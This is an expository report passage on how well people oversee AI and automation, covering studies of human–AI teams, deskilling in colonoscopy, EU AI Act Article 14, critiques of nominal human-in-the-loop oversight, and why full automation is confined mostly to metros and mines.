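A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews found a similar gap in medicine. Fifty physicians, half of whom had access to the language model GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why those with access scored lower than the model alone. It also used only six cases and a model that is now old.

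*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the original team, used AI agents to find, read and analyse studies of people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although the two reviews share almost no studies.

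The second figure is based on only 171 results because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. Agents can also misread a study, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The review is less applicable to safety-critical industries because it leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it would exclude a sepsis score like the first Epic model. The agreement between the two reviews still has some value because they cover different kinds of AI.

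### When the automation stops working

Averages over many cases are a poor guide to what happens in the rare cases when a machine fails and a person has to do its job. Linda Onnasch and colleagues studied such failures in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it did more of one function, such as analysing information, or also took on a later one, such as deciding or acting.

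Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more was automated (−0.29).

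The trade-off was much steeper where automation crossed from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. Six experiments are very few, and not all of them tested a breakdown. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people who still choose the action have to keep track of what is going on. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad response to a failure would be serious. They found no intermediate degree of automation that brought the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

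*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) reports that after automation fails, operators can be slower or less accurate than if they had done the task manually all along.

Nearly all the participants in the 18 experiments were novices, most of them students. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about predicting behaviour in complex systems, including from experiments like these, and would rather develop design principles from observation. This is a good reason not to apply the figures to a control room or cockpit, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which accidents such as the one in Tempe also suggest.

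### Skill after doctors get used to AI

Reviewers can correct only the errors they recognise, so c may also fall if people lose skill by relying on the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

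In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it into routine practice. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for other factors did not remove it.

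Sánchez calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients might explain the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the fall would last. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also advises caution. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a Norwegian trial, reports that evidence is scarce on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill over time. Even if the fall is real, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill because they had come to expect a prompt.

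Even with a loss of this size, a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used the AI in more than about 40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate combines the smaller gain from the two trials, about 9 points with the AI on, with the Polish loss of 6 points with it off. It is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. The main risk would be to patients whose doctor has become used to the AI and then works without it, for example during a computer failure or after moving to another hospital.

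### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI. This category includes AI in many medical devices and in listed uses such as hiring, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

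- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

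A hospital could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by having someone monitor the system, because the article does not generally require a person to approve every decision. It also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. Cars and aircraft are mostly covered by their own EU safety laws, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they add rules on AI to those laws.

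These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, The National Law Review reported.

### Why critics think such rules can do harm

The policy researcher Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in a 2022 paper about government algorithms. He argues that the rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research suggests that they mostly cannot. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm, put an official nominally in charge of it and claim to have dealt with the risk. Green says such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence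 that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to describe claims that a system is safe because a human is "in the loop", when those claims do not explain what that person does. They point out that organisations can benefit legally from such claims. Some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid them by involving a person. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

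Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Tempe crash is often given as an example, since prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. It fits only partly, because the driver could have prevented the collision by watching the road.

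An experiment with 274 people suggests that a designer could easily create such a position. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, they had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. An AI let some participants choose from all six actions and restricted others to four, two or one. In the first nine situations, it always left the correct action available.

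Participants made better decisions only when the AI left them a single option. In the tenth situation, where every option led to a crash, participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants rarely rejected every option, doing so in about 3% of decisions when they had only one and in fewer than 2% in each of the other groups.

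So oversight improved the result most when the overseers had the least to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human in that case. The simulated AI made no mistakes until the last round, so obeying it looked better than it would with a real system. If a company put a real employee in front of a single button and blamed that employee for a crash, the situation would closely fit Elish's description.

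### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human control reply that they mean more than a nominal check. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say control is meaningful only if people understand how a system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively and can be held responsible. In high-risk tasks such as robotic surgery, they want AI only to support a person, who makes the final decision. They also argue that if nobody is in control, nobody is clearly responsible for harm and the public loses trust. This argument does not depend on whether human control makes decisions more accurate.

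This reply is a valid objection to careless uses of the phrase "human in the loop", and Article 14 also requires effective oversight. But the reply does not address Green's main point, that people may be unable to meet the conditions. Liu and Xu describe what good control would look like but do not measure how often overseers achieve it. Someone can also be held accountable without a human check. For example, Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its eye test.

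In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only ten of the 74 papers. People who use a system for years might do better than these participants.

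People who oversee an AI might get better at it if they find out when they were wrong, but many rarely do. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a mammogram may not learn for two years that it was cancer, if anyone tells her at all. The experiments may therefore be fairly realistic about many jobs but a poor guide to how well people could do with feedback.

A single test would satisfy both Green's proposal and the defenders' conditions. Overseers would review a realistic mix of correct and incorrect outputs, so that a regulator could see how many errors they catch and how many they add. A maker whose overseers failed the test could still sell the system for a task where mistakes do little harm.

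### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply given it with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may discourage companies from using them.

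*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same order in safety engineering, where experts list the ways a machine could hurt someone. An engineer who starts from an AI-generated list tends to check what is on it, and has less time and inclination to look for what is missing. Suppose the AI finds 60% of the hazards, and an engineer working separately would find 70% of the rest. Together they find 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. If reading the AI's list first halves the engineer's chance of spotting what it missed, the total drops to 74%, barely more than the engineer might have found alone. These numbers are invented, and Siddique's model has not been tested on real teams. Lehnen and colleagues had radiologists and AI work separately at a German breast-screening unit, which found extra cancers but also led to more recalls.

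Feedback looks promising, particularly together with explanations. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, people who received the AI's explanations but no feedback did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval includes zero and it comes from only 24 results. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain the difference in results. A hospital could try giving feedback by regularly showing staff old cases with known outcomes.

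Designers can also divide a decision, assigning the AI and the person the parts each does better, instead of having the AI make the whole decision and a person make it again. The 2024 review included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for pairs that divided the work, but they warn that their comparison does not show that the division caused the difference.

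Changes to the screen and the job can make oversight more bearable. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers then redesigned the screen, with a filter that let the tutors concentrate on the conversations they chose and a sharing function that put them in touch with each other. Both helped, but the tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers conclude that a better screen is no substitute for corrections that change how the system later behaves. A study of eight tutors in a low-risk job is weak evidence about hospitals, though boredom is probably at least as much of a problem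 on a night shift.

The remedy with perhaps the most consistent support is to collect independent judgements from people and AI and combine them with a statistical rule, which removes the person's final say. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly got better results this way than from either people or AI alone. A screening programme could ask the radiologist and the software for separate estimates and use a formula to decide whom to recall. The radiologist's opinion would then count in every case, but she could no longer overrule the result, and under a law like Article 14 someone else would need the authority to do so.

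## Why full automation remains rare

Full automation has become fairly common only in metros and mines. On some metro lines, nobody on the train can overrule the software, and few passengers think about it. These two industries are a good starting point for working out what prevents full automation elsewhere.

### Trains with no staff on board

Rail engineers use four grades of automation for trains. At Grade 1, a driver controls the train, and safety equipment applies the brakes if it goes too fast. At Grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab starts it and deals with emergencies. Grade 3 trains have an attendant on board instead of a driver. Grade 4 trains can run with no staff on board.

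By the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one Grade 4 line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network. (Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km for the same year, from another UITP study that may have counted differently.) Riyadh has since opened a 176 km driverless network, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)* (2025).

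On a typical modern line, each train reports its position by radio. The signalling system sets how far the train may go, and a computer on board keeps it slow enough to stop before that point. At a station, the train lines up its doors with doors in a screen along the platform edge, and it leaves only when both sets have closed. If it loses contact with the signalling system, it stops. Staff in a control centre supervise the line, talk to passengers and send help.

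The train can run on fixed rules, without machine learning, because the builders kept most surprises off the line. The train cannot steer, and no pedestrian or cyclist crosses its path. The remaining events, such as a blocked door, smoke or an ill passenger, are few enough for the operator to plan a response to each.

### Mine trucks on private roads

The machinery maker Komatsu introduced the first commercial driverless haulage system for mines in 2008, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. In July 2026, surface mines had 5,684 autonomous haul trucks, 3,843 of them in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*. The count includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so some may still have drivers. Mining Technology reports that the figure was 2,080 two years earlier.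 Its 2025 article forecast close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, a number the industry passed within about a year.

A mine is less orderly than a metro, but its operator still decides who may enter and where they may drive. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends keeping driverless trucks apart from other vehicles where possible and considering separate roads for light vehicles. It also suggests stopping work in bad weather and says the system should shut down to a safe state if part of it fails.

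The separation can fail. PACE Today describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart whose driver suffered minor injuries. The mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system, and the driver did not know what the truck was about to do.

Full automation is easier in metros and mines because one organisation controls the whole site and a vehicle in trouble can usually stop. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and power grid operators cannot switch off the grid whenever they are unsure. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who must use uncertain forecasts to choose among a huge number of possible actions before an overloaded line disconnects automatically. A bad choice can set off further failures across the network.

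### Proving that deaths are rare

One possible reason full automation remains rare is that it is hard to prove safe enough. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do.

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate as high as p with 95% confidence, the distance must be so long that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

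(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a very small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, which makes p 0.0000000109 and n about 275 million miles. The same rule gives very different answers for other kinds of harm:

| Harm | Rate to rule out | Distance or time needed without a single case |
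|---|---|---|
| Reported injury in a US crash | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death in a US crash | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's system | 1 per billion flight hours, the usual certification limit | 3 billion flight hours |

A single death during testing would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate it.

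Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale, because a fleet of 100 would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in about 16 months. The calculation is therefore less discouraging than it was in 2016, but only for a company that already has thousands of cars carrying passengers.

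The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A software update breaks this assumption. The update may be harmless, but miles driven with the old version cannot show that. Engineers can replay old situations in simulation and argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies. This is sensible, but the case for safety then depends on their judgement about the software as well as on the miles driven. Waymo's trouble on freeways came back after an update meant to fix it.

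Moving to a new city raises the same problem. Millions of miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in snow. Mines also have to recheck their trucks, but they can do it in private. The supplier of six converted trucks for a gold mine in Western Australia tested the system at another operation and prepared the site before the trucks began working without safety drivers, according to EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). The trucks started with day shifts only.

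The difficulty of proving that a system is safe is a strong explanation for aircraft and cars, where the worst outcomes are extremely rare. It is a weaker explanation for many medical tests. For example, enough people with diabetes have eye disease that a trial with complete results for 819 people could measure how often screening software misses it.

### Situations the software has not met

Learned software usually does best in situations where it has had many examples, and engineers can fix only the failures they know about. So after years of fixes, many of the remaining faults will be in situations that the fleet has rarely or never met.

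As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, each occurring once in a billion miles. A fleet would then meet one odd situation every million miles. After 100 million miles it would have met about 100, but about 90% of the next hundred would still be of kinds it had never seen. Even after a billion miles, the figure would be about 37%.

People lack the same experience, but they can often work out what an unfamiliar scene means. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway knows to avoid it. Better AI could make the most difference here, because software that could work out why someone had put cones across a road would not need an example of every possible arrangement.

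### Laws that require a person

Some laws require a person to be in charge. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries apply, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated driving system to meet this requirement if the system complies with national law. Germany has permitted driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but its law requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely. US airlines must fly with at least two pilots, one of whom has final authority over the aircraft. American states generally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Utah had to suspend some of its rules for its experiment with AI prescribing.

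These laws can prevent full automation even where the technology works, but governments can change them, as with the amended convention and Utah's agreement. Changing the law also requires deciding who is responsible for a mistake, which is simpler in a mine. The Western Australian code sets out separate responsibilities for the companies that build the system and those that use it, and the mine's operator already has a legal duty to protect everyone on the site.

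### What the driver's wage has to cover

Removing a driver saves a wage but adds other costs. Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour and a remote assistant $30, and that each assistant looks after 43 cars, which was Waymo's ratio in February. The extra sensors and computers cost $50,000 per car and last five years. The company also spends $1 billion a year on engineering, mapping and testing. All the dollar amounts are invented, but they show which costs matter:

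| Cost per hour of driving | 3,000 cars, 15 hours a day | 30,000 cars, 15 hours a day | 30,000 cars, 3 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Sensors and computers | $1.83 | $1.83 | $9.13 |
| Engineering, mapping and testing | $60.88 | $6.09 | $30.44 |
| Total | $63.41 | $8.62 | $40.27 |

In this example, only the large fleet that drives all day costs less than paying drivers. Remote staff add little to the cost at this ratio, although they would cost $15 an hour per car if each could look after only two cars. Narrow operating conditions raise costs much more because they leave expensive equipment idle. Level 3 cars that could drive themselves only in traffic jams had a similar problem.

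Mine trucks can work day and night, which makes the saving larger. Keeping one truck running for all 168 hours of a week takes four drivers working 42 hours each. According to Pitts, the Chinese supplier CiDi reports about one remote supervisor for every 100 trucks at some sites. Pitts warns that the ratio depends on the mine's layout, its traffic and how often trucks need help.

Automation also lets a metro operator run trains closer together and add trains without needing extra drivers. But these benefits are easiest to achieve on a new line. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, which runs automated lines, describes converting an existing line without disrupting service as a major challenge.

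### Whether people expect more of machines

Surveys suggest that people demand more safety from machines. In a survey published in 2019 by Peng Liu and colleagues, 499 people judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable. For the same level of acceptance, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2021 that Americans also want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver, partly because most Americans think they drive better than average. To such people, a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than their own driving.

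People's survey answers may differ from what they do when a driverless taxi is the quickest way home, as Waymo's popularity suggests. A professor RATP Dev interviewed said public acceptance of driverless metros in the Paris region is remarkably high, while an American consultant told the company that people in the US can feel insecure on a train without staff. This reluctance seems to fade with experience. It probably matters more after an accident, when a company needs another chance from the public and regulators.

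### The case against slow rules and professional interests

Some people think full automation is rare mainly because regulators are slow and professions protect their work. Metros provide some of the best evidence for this view. They have few of the problems that make cars hard to automate, and some lines have been driverless since 1981, yet 89% of the world's metro length still isn't driverless. Old tunnels explain only part of this, because UITP's figures imply that driverless (Grade 4) lines accounted for just under a third of the growth in metro length between 2020 and 2023. If safety were the only obstacle, that share should have been much higher.

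Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but each still has a driver in the cab. Rail unions oppose driverless trains, but the line also has no platform doors, and Transport for London has judged that converting the Underground would cost billions of pounds and be poor value.

In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and reduced the dose if their breathing weakened. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed it, and the company withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales. But Sedasys was suitable only for fairly healthy adults and lighter sedation, which may have limited demand regardless of the opposition. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in every self-driving heavy truck, but the governor vetoed it.

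Rules that delay driverless cars could also lead to more deaths. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, early release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. This is a serious argument against demanding perfection, but it depends on regulators being able to tell when cars have become 10% safer, and the mileage calculation shows how hard that is.

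Professional interests clearly influence the rules, and they may explain a good deal about metros and some medical tasks. They explain much less about California's freeway ban on Waymo or EASA's doubts about leaving one pilot at the controls, because there were good safety reasons for both. EASA's conclusion is not wrong just because pilots' unions had their own reasons to welcome it.

### What better AI would change

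| Explanation | What better AI would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Safer cars would be more likely to pass a long test | The length of the test, and fresh doubts after each change |
| Rare events | Software could handle more situations it has never met | Some surprises, and cases where stopping is dangerous |
| Law | Regulators would have better evidence for changing the rules | The choice of who answers for a mistake |
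| Cost | Fewer calls for help and fewer restrictions on where and when cars can drive | Vehicles, control centres and platform doors |
| Acceptance | Fewer accidents to frighten people | A stricter standard for machines |
| Professional interests | Very little | Disputes over jobs, pay and status |

Better AI would make a car more likely to pass a safety test, although the test would be just as long. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has about a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 74% chance.

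Cities could also make the task easier, as metro builders did, by giving driverless vehicles their own lanes and keeping everyone else out. That would work for a shuttle between a station and an airport, but not for most taxi trips, because passengers want to go to places where other people are walking, cycling and driving.
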